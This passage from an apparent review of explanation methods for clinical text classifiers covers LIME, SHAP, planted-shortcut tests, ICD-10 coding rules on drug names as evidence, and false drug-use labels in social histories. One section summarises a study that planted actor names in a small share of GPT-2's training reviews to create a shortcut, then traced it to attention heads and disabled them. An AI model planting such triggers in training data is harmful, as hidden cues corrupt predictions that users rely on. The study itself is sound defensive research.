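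SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the words of a note one by one in random order. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

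The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those words come before word i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each word an additive score, only this one meets all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls if the model changes so that the word contributes more.

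Suppose a note consists of three words, "thirst", "T2DM" (type 2 diabetes mellitus) and "semaglutide". A hypothetical classifier gives a 0.90 probability of diabetes to any version of the note that contains the abbreviation or the drug name. It gives 0.30 to "thirst" alone and 0.10 to an empty note.

| Method | Thirst | T2DM | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
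| LIME, narrow neighborhood (σ = 0.25) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| LIME, all eight versions weighted equally | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The SHAP score for "semaglutide" is its average effect on the output across the six possible orders of adding the three words. In two orders it comes first and raises the output by 0.80. In one it follows "thirst" alone and raises the output by 0.60. In the other three "T2DM" is already there, so the drug adds nothing. The average is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.37.

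Deleting one word at a time misses the drug because the abbreviation left in the note can take its place. LIME and SHAP both detect the drug, but LIME's score depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.25 and cosine distance, the complete note has a weight of 1, the two-word versions 0.58 and the one-word versions 0.06, so the versions in which the drug matters barely affect LIME's fit. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns about this dependence on the size of the neighborhood and notes that LIME's scores need not add up to the difference they are meant to explain. If all versions have equal weight, the fitted formula gives the complete note an impossible probability of 1.10.

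For a patient who takes semaglutide to lose weight, the most important number for a developer is the classifier's output when the text contains the drug but not the abbreviation, which is 0.90. None of these scores provides that number. A score of 0.37 is a reason to test the classifier on text without the abbreviation, but it does not replace that test.

A real note has too many subsets to try them all, so SHAP programs work from samples. One method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear formula as LIME does, but gives the most weight to versions of the note that are nearly complete or nearly empty. SHAP programs also differ in how they treat a hidden word. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the output for a partial note is the classifier's average output over all notes that share the visible words. A drug name could then get credit even if the classifier ignores it, because notes with that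 drug tend to contain other words that the classifier uses. The usual approximation treats the words as independent, which avoids this problem but runs the classifier on combinations of words that clinicians would rarely write.

### LIME on kidney-stone summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a classifier trained on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones. The classifier predicted whether a patient had stayed in the hospital longer than the group's median, rather than a diagnosis, so the study shows how LIME behaves on clinical text but not whether diagnostic classifiers rely on drug names. Miok and colleagues also discuss SHAP but ran only LIME.

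In each of 20 summaries, the ten words with the highest LIME scores were deleted one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp drop in the classifier's confidence, but after three or four, further deletions changed little. Deleting random words lowered confidence more gradually. LIME had therefore found words that mattered to the classifier, so it may help find a single dominant cue. The lower-ranked words were much less useful, although deleting them may also have changed little because confidence had little further to fall.

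Miok and colleagues then counted which words appeared most often in the 20 top-ten lists. Many were underscores, numbers and common words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After removing these, they found that the most frequent words included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy", a procedure in which a doctor inspects the bladder with a small camera. They treat the common words as a weakness of LIME because such words seem implausible as evidence, but the classifier may really have used them. It processed only the first 1,024 tokens of each summary. "Your" is typical of the instructions to the patient at the end, which would fit within that limit only if the summary was short. The classifier might therefore have used the word as a sign of a short summary, and short summaries probably go with short stays. This is only a guess, but it would explain the word's high rank. If it is right,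 removing common words from the list would hide the shortcut.

Common words can also carry medical meaning. In an example from *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a BERT classifier labeled a medical report as showing no abnormality, and LIME ranked "no" as the most important word. Radiologists use that word to rule out findings, so it is a legitimate cue.

In the third demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to produce 500 versions with words missing. The classifier still gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One scored 0.778 although it had lost the word "chest" and most of its grammar. They conclude that LIME bases its explanations partly on texts unlike any in the classifier's training data, and that confident outputs on such texts mean little.

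The objection is sound, but this demonstration is weak evidence for it. The intact note's score is not reported, so it is unclear how surprising 86 high scores are. The intact note was also unlike the training data, which came from patients with kidney stones. A classifier that relied on one or two words would produce the same pattern, because it would keep giving high scores as long as those words remained. The version that scored 0.778 still contained "nitroglycerin", a heart drug. Deleting that word too would have shown whether the score depended on it.

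### Restricting LIME to clinical terms

One remedy is to let LIME delete only medically relevant words. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TT-XAI* on the same 467 summaries. For each summary, they made a list of up to 512 key phrases, chosen by a program that looks for central words, and added the terms found by Med7, which recognizes drug names and related details. LIME could delete only words from this list.

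They compared the two versions of LIME on 20 long-stay patients whom the classifier had labeled correctly. They again deleted the top-ranked words one by one, but this time measured the area under the curve of the remaining probability, where smaller is better. The restricted version scored 0.668 and the ordinary one 0.742. This is a modest improvement on very few cases, and the paper gives no margin of error.

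Restricting LIME to the list seems sensible for finding treatment cues, because the list includes drug names by design. But LIME then can't find a cue that nobody put on the list, such as a heading or the word "Your". A developer could run LIME with and without the restriction and look closely at the words that rank highly only without it.

The same study also trained classifiers on the key phrases alone. The classifier was correct for 67 percent of patients when given 1,024 tokens of ordinary text, and for 74 percent when given the same amount of key phrases. Labeling every stay as long would have been correct for 53 percent. The classifier evidently did not need grammar. The key phrases may also have helped because they came from the whole summary and could include treatments recorded near the end, whereas the ordinary text was cut off at 1,024 tokens.

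*LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the broken copies with fluent rewrites, which should be closer to the text the classifier was trained on. But a fluent rewrite without a drug name may have to change other words as well, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to the drug name.

### Why a planted shortcut is a stronger test

If LIME highlights "Your" in a kidney-stone summary, either the classifier used the word or LIME's explanation is wrong, and the scores alone cannot show which. Researchers can plant a shortcut to test the explanation method on a cue they know the classifier uses. They add to the training data a cue that predicts the label, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and then check whether the method ranks it first.

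In an early version of this idea, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of the images LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

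They also found a textual shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was correct for 94 percent of held-back messages, but the words LIME highlighted included "Posting", which came from the message headers. It appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier was correct for only 57 percent of websites about the two subjects. Training without many of these accidental words lowered accuracy to 89 percent on the held-back messages but raised it to 69 percent on the websites.

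Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned planting shortcuts into a systematic test for text. They copied some of the texts in three datasets, inserted made-up tokens into the copies, and let those tokens decide the label. They then tested the trained classifiers on new texts whose labels depended only on the tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data were correct 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Those trained on the data with planted tokens were correct at least 99.7 percent of the time, a difference that only the tokens could explain.

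With a BERT classifier and 3,000 altered copies of each text, LIME ranked the planted token first in 98 to 100 percent of texts when that token alone decided the label. When the label depended on two tokens, either because both had to be present or because their order mattered, planted tokens filled only 59 to 88 percent of the top two places. Many clinical cues also depend on combinations of words, since "insulin" means something different after "mother takes" than after "patient takes".

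LIME's results also depended on its settings. It usually did better when it replaced words with a placeholder than when it deleted them. With 100 altered copies instead of 3,000, its success with single tokens fell to between 67 and 91 percent. A much simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's internal representation, did better than LIME on BERT. But on an older type of network, it usually found only about half of the planted tokens when the shortcut had two of them. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success with one kind of model or shortcut does not guarantee success with another. The film reviews they used averaged about 200 tokens, roughly a seventh of the median MIMIC summary in the Optum study, and most methods did worse on longer texts.

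### Tracing a planted shortcut to attention heads

LIME and SHAP identify influential words but not the parts of the model that respond to them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for those parts in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted actors' names in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (about 0.3 percent), so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

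That was enough to lower the classifier's accuracy on positive test reviews from 84 percent with the original names to 54 percent with the "bad" actor's name inserted. For negative reviews, inserting the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70 to 33 percent. When the names appeared in 1 percent of the training reviews, the classifier always predicted the label associated with the name, regardless of the rest of the review. Accuracy still fell by 4 percentage points when each name appeared in only 0.1 percent of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label. A drug name that appears in only a few dozen notes could plausibly become a shortcut in the same way, although larger models and longer texts may behave differently.

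Eshuijs and colleagues traced the route from name to label by running the same review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random one. They then copied the internal values of one component from one run into the other. If the predicted label shifted, that component was part of the route. An early layer retrieved information linked to the name, and a few attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) near the end of the network passed it on to the prediction. Copying the values along this route reproduced 57 percent of the "bad" actor's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones.

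They turned the finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the attention heads that push the prediction strongly toward one label. For each token, it multiplies the attention that a head pays to the token by the evidence for a label that the head would pass on, then adds up the results:

score(i) = Σ over selected heads [attention to token i × label evidence from token i].

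LIME ranked planted names above random ones about as reliably as the new method did. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold, and it needed only one run of the classifier, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only over the internet don't normally provide.

Because the method identifies specific heads, Eshuijs and colleagues could also switch them off. The misleading names had lowered the classifier's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, and switching off the heads reduced that drop to 6 points. On reviews with the original names, accuracy changed by less than 1 point. This worked well partly because an actor's name gives no useful information about whether a review is positive. A drug name is often useful evidence for a diagnosis, so switching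 off the heads that respond to it could also remove evidence that the developer wants to keep. Eshuijs and colleagues add that other heads can compensate for those switched off, and that nobody has shown that the model processes other kinds of shortcut in the same way.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

The researchers in these text experiments knew which cue to look for because they had planted it, but a hospital that buys a classifier doesn't know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the hospital's situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They didn't test LIME or SHAP.

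The attribution methods could find a visible tag when the researchers examined images that contained it, but explanations for images without the tag gave little sign of a problem. The methods also often highlighted the tag for a model that did not use it. For drug names, this means that a highlighted drug is not proof that the classifier used it, and that an auditor who never looks at notes containing the drug will probably miss the problem.

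They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a program that classified dog breeds. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty program with any type of explanation, and their median rating was 3. Among those who had been warned, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group used a method that tests whether a program responds to a concept named in advance. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

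Another approach is to search for unusual predictions rather than particular words. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Modality Decides?* for classifiers that combine images with text. Their method looks for small edits that change a prediction, measures how much of the change comes from the image and how much from the text, and flags cases where the balance is unusual for that classifier. In one test, they planted a hospital marker in 6 percent of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, and the method ranked every case that relied on the marker above every case that did not. They also planted a line of text beginning with "Site:", but only in an artificial task with handwritten digits. They point out that a common shortcut may not look unusual. If a classifier uses drug names in most of its predictions, the method would not flag its reliance on them.

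### A language model as the auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, search for flaws in such models. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some underestimated the risk of a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws.

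It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 23 of 24 models, since the three audits of each model always agreed. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, though its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model would notice a kind of flaw that nobody had mentioned, which was the difficulty in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

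GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. That figure makes GPT-6 Astra look less reliable than it was, because the test was for large average effects and many of the failed reports described real but small ones. Liu and Yang could not find the reported behavior at all for 15 percent of the checkable reports. Still, audits of the clean models listed more problems than audits of the flawed ones, an average of 17 compared with 10. Anyone who uses such an auditor would have to test each report on the audited model before acting on it, which requires no more access than the auditor had.

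All of these models used tables with 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, not text. A clinical note has thousands of possible words and phrases, so an auditor cannot try them all and must guess which to change. A language model may guess well because it can match drugs with diseases. To test this, researchers could plant a drug shortcut in a text classifier and have a language model audit it by submitting edited notes.

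### Training on the passages that experts marked

If an explanation shows that a classifier uses the wrong words, one response is to teach it the right ones. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using 128,649 pathology reports from US cancer registries. The classifiers had to identify which of 69 body sites each cancer had started in. Registry specialists had marked the passages that justified the answer, and the researchers added 96,679 of these passages to the training data as separate short examples. For comparison, they also trained classifiers with the same number of additional full reports.

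| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports plus marked passages | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports plus additional reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Reports with the marked passages removed | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Marked passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |

The marked passages helped slightly, but additional reports helped more. The gain was somewhat larger for rare cancers in the extended model, which had an extra attention mechanism for phrases. When Metzner and colleagues added passages for only ten common sites, up to 1,000 per site, results were inconsistent and overall performance generally fell.

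Removing the marked passages hardly reduced accuracy. They made up only about 4 percent of the text, and the rest of the reports evidently contained enough information to identify the site. The experiment does not show how much of that information was good evidence, such as a second mention of the organ, and how much was accidental patterns.

Metzner and colleagues also checked whether the extended model paid more attention to the marked words. It did so most when its training data included the marked passages, but additional reports had a similar effect on its attention to individual words. They acknowledge that attention is a doubtful measure of what a model uses.

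Adding marked passages rewards a classifier for recognizing good evidence but does not penalize it for relying on anything else. A classifier trained this way on discharge summaries could learn the symptoms a clinician had marked and still use the drug name whenever it appeared.

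## Medical coding: whether a drug is evidence enough for a diagnosis code

Under US coding rules, a diagnosis code needs a clinician's statement that the patient has the disease, and a prescription does not count as one. This applies even to coding a finished hospital stay, where leakage is not a concern and the case for treating a drug name as evidence should be strongest.

### What the rules require

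The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (CMS and NCHS, 2026) sets out the current rules, which took effect on 1 October 2026. Federal law makes them binding. ICD-10-CM is the American version of the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). CMS is the US agency responsible for Medicare, and NCHS is the agency responsible for health statistics.

A coder assigns a diagnosis code when the patient's provider, meaning a physician or another practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis, has stated that the patient has the condition. Under the official wording, "the provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient," and coders do not check it against clinical criteria. If the record is contradictory, they ask the provider.

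A medication list therefore cannot support a diagnosis code by itself. Neither can an abnormal finding. Coders do not report an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider has indicated that it matters, and although a dietitian may document a patient's body mass index, only the provider can document obesity. A high glucose reading is good evidence for a doctor who is diagnosing diabetes, but it is not enough for a coder. Unlike the name of a blood-pressure drug, the abbreviation "HTN" is proper evidence for a code, because a physician who writes it has stated that the patient has hypertension.

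Antiretroviral drugs treat HIV, but people without HIV also take some of them to prevent infection, so a prescription for one of those drugs does not establish that the patient has HIV.

| What the provider documented for a patient taking antiretrovirals | Code |
|---|---|
| HIV disease, an HIV-related illness or AIDS | B20 |
| HIV-positive status, with no sign of HIV disease | Z21 |
| A visit for preventive medication (pre-exposure prophylaxis) | Z29.81 |

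A classifier that had learned to assign B20 whenever it found an antiretroviral would label uninfected people who take these drugs as having HIV disease. Codes in older training data may also follow a different practice, since the instruction in the second row was new for fiscal year 2026, according to AAPC, an American organization for medical coders.

Insulin can similarly mislead a classifier, which might well associate it with type 1 diabetes. If the provider has documented diabetes but not its type, and the patient uses insulin, the coder assigns type 2.

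Coders can report an additional diagnosis only if it affected the patient's care, for example by requiring treatment, so a drug can help show that a documented condition qualifies. Some codes describe the treatment itself, such as Z79.4 for long-term use of insulin. If a test result is abnormal and the provider has prescribed something for it, the coder may ask the provider whether to add a diagnosis, and the provider decides.

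The rules also allow some uncertainty, as long as the provider expresses it. For hospital inpatients, coders treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were established, but they do not do this for outpatients.

### What human coders mark as evidence

Hospital codes don't normally come with a record of the sentences that justified them. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to recode MIMIC-III records and highlight their evidence. One team covered 302 hospital stays and marked enough text to justify each code, highlighting 3,934 passages. Another covered 52 of the same stays under the rules for billing physicians' services and tried to mark all the evidence, highlighting 5,563 passages. The passages averaged about two tokens.

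Most of the published examples name a disease or a procedure. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) examined the same passages and found that the coders had marked evidence for essential hypertension 133 times but used only eight different strings, including "hypertension", "HTN" and "hypertensive". Neither paper includes a drug name among its examples, but neither counts how often the coders marked one, so the share is unknown. A program that recognizes drug names could produce the count quickly, if someone first excluded the codes for which a drug is the right evidence, such as those for long-term drug use.

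The coders needed discussion to reach agreement. On the first three charts, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.53 for the first team and 0.24 for the second. It rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after the coders reviewed each other's work. Much of the early disagreement was harmless, because two coders had marked the same diagnosis in different places.

More worryingly, the first team confirmed only 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 original codes, or 45 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that coding standards had changed and note that many records lacked the surgeon's operative notes. Procedure codes made up a third of the missing codes.

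This may be one way classifiers learn treatment cues. Suppose a physician stated a diagnosis in a note that is missing from the database, and the discharge summary mentions only the drug. The training example then pairs the drug with the code without a stated diagnosis, so the classifier can reduce its error only by using the drug or some other indirect sign. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which describes a coding system of several language-model agents, used MDACE for evaluation partly because of such doubts about the original codes.

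### How closely attributions match the coders' evidence

Cheng and colleagues first tested a convolutional network's attention weights. They counted a token as evidence if its weight exceeded a threshold, then compared the result with the coders' highlighting. The F1 score was 36.2. They also trained a version that received a penalty when its attention differed from the highlighted text:

loss = error on the codes + λ × difference between attention and highlighted evidence.

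The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training on evidence raised the F1 score for evidence to 43.0 and left accuracy on the codes almost unchanged. In one example, the coder had marked "Acute Renal Failure" as evidence for the acute kidney failure code. The ordinary network highlighted "renal" and "creatinine", a blood test of kidney function. The version trained on evidence highlighted the diagnosis, which a coder would need, though a nephrologist might prefer the first explanation.

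Highlighted evidence is expensive to collect. Edin and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, reported explanations of comparable or better quality without training on it. They trained models to rely less on irrelevant tokens and combined two kinds of attribution in a method called AttInGrad:

score(i) = attention to token i × size of (input i × gradient i).

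The input is the list of numbers that represents the token, and the gradient measures how sensitive the predicted code is to small changes in those numbers. A token scores highly only if the model attends to it and the predicted code is sensitive to it. Beckh and colleagues point out that the method still used some of the coders' highlighting to set the threshold above which a token counts as evidence.

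They then examined two of Edin and colleagues' models on 61 discharge summaries. The better one, which had been trained on the coders' evidence, found at least one correct token in roughly 80 percent of cases. In about half of the complete mismatches, the highlighted text still had the same meaning as the coder's evidence, such as the same diagnosis elsewhere in the summary.

Sometimes the models highlighted a drug alongside the disease, such as "ACE" with "hypertension" (ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure) or "acyclovir" with "shingles". Beckh and colleagues regard this as a possible spurious correlation, because doctors can prescribe a drug for more than one disease. They argue that a drug the patient was already taking is a sign of the disease but should not be the main explanation, and that a drug given after the diagnosis does not explain it at all. That standard is sensible for justifying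 a code, but "acyclovir" may still accurately explain why the model made its prediction. Removing the word from the display would make the explanation look better to a coder without changing the prediction.

The 80 percent figure does not measure how common such highlights are, because a model that highlights both "hypertension" and "ACE" still gets a match, though not an exact one, for overlapping with the coder's evidence. The evaluation also covered only codes that the human coders had assigned. Reliance on a drug would do the most damage in codes that a model added wrongly, and these have no human evidence to compare with.

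MDACE could support a more direct test, in which a researcher deletes every passage that the coders marked for a code and checks whether the classifier still predicts that code. If it does, deleting the drug names as well would show whether the prediction depended on them. The 52 charts with complete evidence suit this test best, because in the others an unmarked statement of the diagnosis may remain.

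### Keeping only the medical mentions

Another approach is to shorten the note before training. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, built a filter for MIMIC-IV discharge summaries that works in four steps:

1. One model finds medical mentions and sorts them into disorders, abnormal findings, normal findings, procedures, medications, and health context such as smoking or allergies.
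2. A second model decides whether each mention is present, absent, possible, hypothetical, or about someone other than the patient.
3. The program removes normal findings and anything absent or hypothetical. It keeps possible diagnoses, in line with the inpatient coding rules, but keeps drugs and procedures only if they are marked as present.
4. It joins the remaining mentions in their original order, adds section headings and a label for each type, and passes the result to PLM-CA, a variant of the PLM-ICD coding model.

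The median summary shrank from 1,627 words to 353, and training took 10.9 hours instead of 28.8. Accuracy fell slightly. Douglas and colleagues also trained the model on smaller selections, which give some idea of how much the drugs contributed.

| Text given to the model | Median words | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 1,627 | 59.6 | 26.1 |
| All retained mentions | 353 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
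| Disorders and procedures only | 112 | 52.1 | 20.8 |
| The same, plus medications | 160 | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| The same, plus health context | 173 | 55.3 | 22.0 |
| The same, plus abnormal findings | 241 | 55.2 | 22.2 |

Adding drugs to disorders and procedures raised micro F1 by 1.2 points and lowered macro F1 by 1.0. Common diagnoses dominate micro F1 because it gives every assigned code equal weight, while macro F1 averages over the codes, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so I would not make much of the two scores moving in opposite directions. But drugs clearly helped less than health context, which added about the same amount of text.

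One would expect a small gain if the diagnosis is usually stated elsewhere in the note. Such a gain doesn't show that the model doesn't use drug names, since a model can use a redundant cue without becoming more accurate.

The filter makes medications a larger share of the text. Adding them lengthened the median input by about 48 words, which is roughly 3 percent of the original summary but 14 percent of the filtered one. Disorders also take up a larger share, so the balance between the two may change little. The remaining drug mentions are probably stronger cues, because the filter has removed drugs that clinicians only considered or that the patient did not take. Douglas and colleagues did not test whether the filtered model relies on drugs more than the original does. A researcher could easily test this by using their labels to delete every medication mention and then running the trained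 model again.

The filter also makes explanations easier to read. When AttInGrad selects one token, the program displays the whole mention, so a coder might see "history of large anterior MI in past" instead of "MI", which helps distinguish an old heart attack from a new one. But the model may not have used the extra words, and Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that they improved plausibility without directly addressing faithfulness.

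Douglas and colleagues came closest to counting misleading drug evidence when they checked 200 wrongly predicted codes. In 45 percent of cases the highlighted text fully supported the code, which suggests that the hospital's coders may have missed some diagnoses. In 17 percent the text was insufficient, often because it named a drug or device associated with the code instead of the condition. They do not separate drugs from devices, so drugs alone must account for less than 17 percent.

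### Language models that quote their evidence

Newer systems often look for evidence before choosing a code. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract diagnoses, conditions, symptoms and descriptions of clinical status, each with a supporting quotation. It then searches the ICD hierarchy for possible codes for each one, and the language model checks them against the note and some of the coding rules. The system assigned codes more accurately than earlier systems on MDACE and two other datasets.

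The extraction step has no separate category for drugs, which should help. But the final check includes the full note, so a drug can still influence the decision. The system also accepts codes that the model rates as only "possible". The inpatient rules allow a possible diagnosis only when the provider has described it that way, so the model's rating would not be enough.

*From Documents to Spans* (2026) trains a language model to write out the evidence before the codes. To score the evidence, GPT-5.1 matches each extracted passage with at most one passage from a human coder. An extra drug name therefore has no match and can lower the score, unlike in the overlap figure from Beckh and colleagues.

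A quotation does not prove that the model relied on the quoted text. This matters less in coding than elsewhere, because a human coder can check whether the quoted sentence states the diagnosis. If the only quotation is a drug name, the coder knows to reject the code or ask the physician.

### When an inferred code becomes a claim

A patient's codes help determine what the insurer pays, so an unsupported code can lead to an unsupported claim. For example, in the invented notes from the years when semaglutide was widely used for weight loss, 105 patients have notes that mention the drug, and 45 of them have diabetes. Suppose physicians stated the diagnosis for 40 of the 45, and a program adds a diabetes code for all 105.

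| Invented figures | Codes | Supported by the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic, diagnosis stated | 40 | Yes |
| Diabetic, diagnosis not stated | 5 | No |
| Not diabetic | 60 | No |

The program is right about 45 patients, but the record supports only 40 of its codes. For the other five, the coder should ask the physician, who can add the diagnosis if it is correct. A program that used drugs to suggest such questions could be useful, but it would be unsafe if it submitted the codes automatically.

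In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses. The health department's Inspector General audits these payments and uses pharmacy data to choose which diagnoses to examine. One warning sign is a diagnosis of embolism, a blocked blood vessel, in a patient who received no blood thinner. Auditors then check whether the medical record supports the diagnosis.

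Using drugs this way is sounder than inferring a diagnosis from them. Most patients with a recent embolism receive a blood thinner, so its absence is a good reason to look more closely. Taking a blood thinner is much weaker evidence of an embolism, because patients also take blood thinners for atrial fibrillation and other conditions. If a program inferred the code from a blood thinner, the code would also pass the pharmacy check automatically, and only a review of the record would show that no physician had made the diagnosis.

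## Drug use inferred from alcohol and tobacco: a controlled test on social histories

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether and how often language models infer illicit or recreational drug use from mentions of drinking or smoking. People had read every note and recorded what it stated, which made unsupported labels easier to count. Although the cue is another substance rather than a medicine, the case belongs with treatment cues because a single word can trigger a label that the text does not support.

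### The comparison

The notes are social histories from MIMIC discharge summaries, short passages about a patient's habits, work and home life. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) describes the collection they come from. Four medical students marked each mention of alcohol, tobacco or drugs and recorded whether the use was current, past or absent. They agreed closely on where the mentions were, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for these categories.

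Sakib and colleagues had each model copy out any words about drug use, then choose a status for them. In their sample note, a patient occasionally drinks alcohol and denies using illicit drugs. The correct status is "none", so "current" or "past" would be a false positive. The false-positive rate is

false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives),

where the true negatives are notes without documented drug use that the model labeled correctly. Leaving out the notes that do document drug use matters because people who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs. Even a perfect model would report drug use more often for them. Among the remaining notes, every report of drug use is an error.

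Sakib and colleagues split these notes by whether they documented current or past drinking, and again by smoking. The groups therefore depend on the patient's documented behavior, so a note that says "denies alcohol" goes in the group without alcohol use even though it contains the word "alcohol".

The paper does not give the group sizes, but its percentages fit 145 notes with alcohol use and 222 without, and 162 notes with smoking and 205 without. These sizes are very probably right, because both splits then add up to 367 notes and, for each model, give the same total number of false positives.

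The total is odd, though, because the MIMIC test set has only 373 notes, and about 39 of the 194 drug mentions in its first release described current or past use. Either some notes came from outside the test set, or the groups include some patients who did use drugs. If the groups include drug users, the published rates are not quite false-positive rates, and comparisons between groups are less exact than they look.

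| False-positive rate | Alcohol use (145) | No alcohol use (222) | Smoking (162) | No smoking (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama-8B, before training on the task | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama-8B, after training on the task | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |
| Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
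| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

Llama and Qwen are general-purpose models from 2024, and Med42 is a version of Llama adapted to medicine. Medical training did not help here, since Med42, given three examples, had a wider gap between drinkers and non-drinkers than the general Llama model of the same size. Qwen's error rate was 53 percent for both smokers and non-smokers, so without the comparison group, its errors on smokers could be mistaken for a smoking shortcut.

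Some of the errors may come from the wording of the task. The sample instruction is to extract all "Drug" text, but it doesn't define the category, and alcohol and nicotine are drugs in ordinary English. A model could produce a false positive by copying out "alcohol" and marking it as current, without inferring anything about cocaine. Examples would clarify the category, which could explain part of Llama's improvement from 66 to 48 percent.

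The two splits also overlap, because 86 patients both drank and smoked. The published rates for this group make it possible to separate the two habits:

| Documented use | Notes | Llama-70B, no examples | Llama-70B, three examples | Llama-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 146 | 19% | 8% | 2% |
| Smoking only | 76 | 47% | 20% | 32% |
| Alcohol only | 59 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Both | 86 | 73% | 51% | 41% |

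Drinking and smoking are each associated with more errors, even without the other. The "no alcohol use" group in the first table includes 76 smokers, which raises its error rate above that of patients with neither habit. Comparing drinkers with this group therefore understates the contrast. The trained model made more errors for smokers than for drinkers, while the larger model made more for drinkers.

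### Deleting the words

Sakib and colleagues deleted the mentions of one substance and reran the models on the same notes, because a difference between groups of patients does not prove that the words "alcohol" or "smoking" caused the errors.

| | Errors for drinkers, full note | Alcohol mentions deleted | Gap to non-drinkers, full note | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 55.2% | 37.4 points | 29.9 points |
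| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 38.6% | 36.6 points | 22.4 points |
| Llama-8B, trained | 32.4% | 26.9% | 20.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Med42-70B | 66.9% | 53.1% | 50.7 points | 36.9 points |
| Qwen-72B | 62.8% | 51.7% | 15.9 points | 6.7 points |

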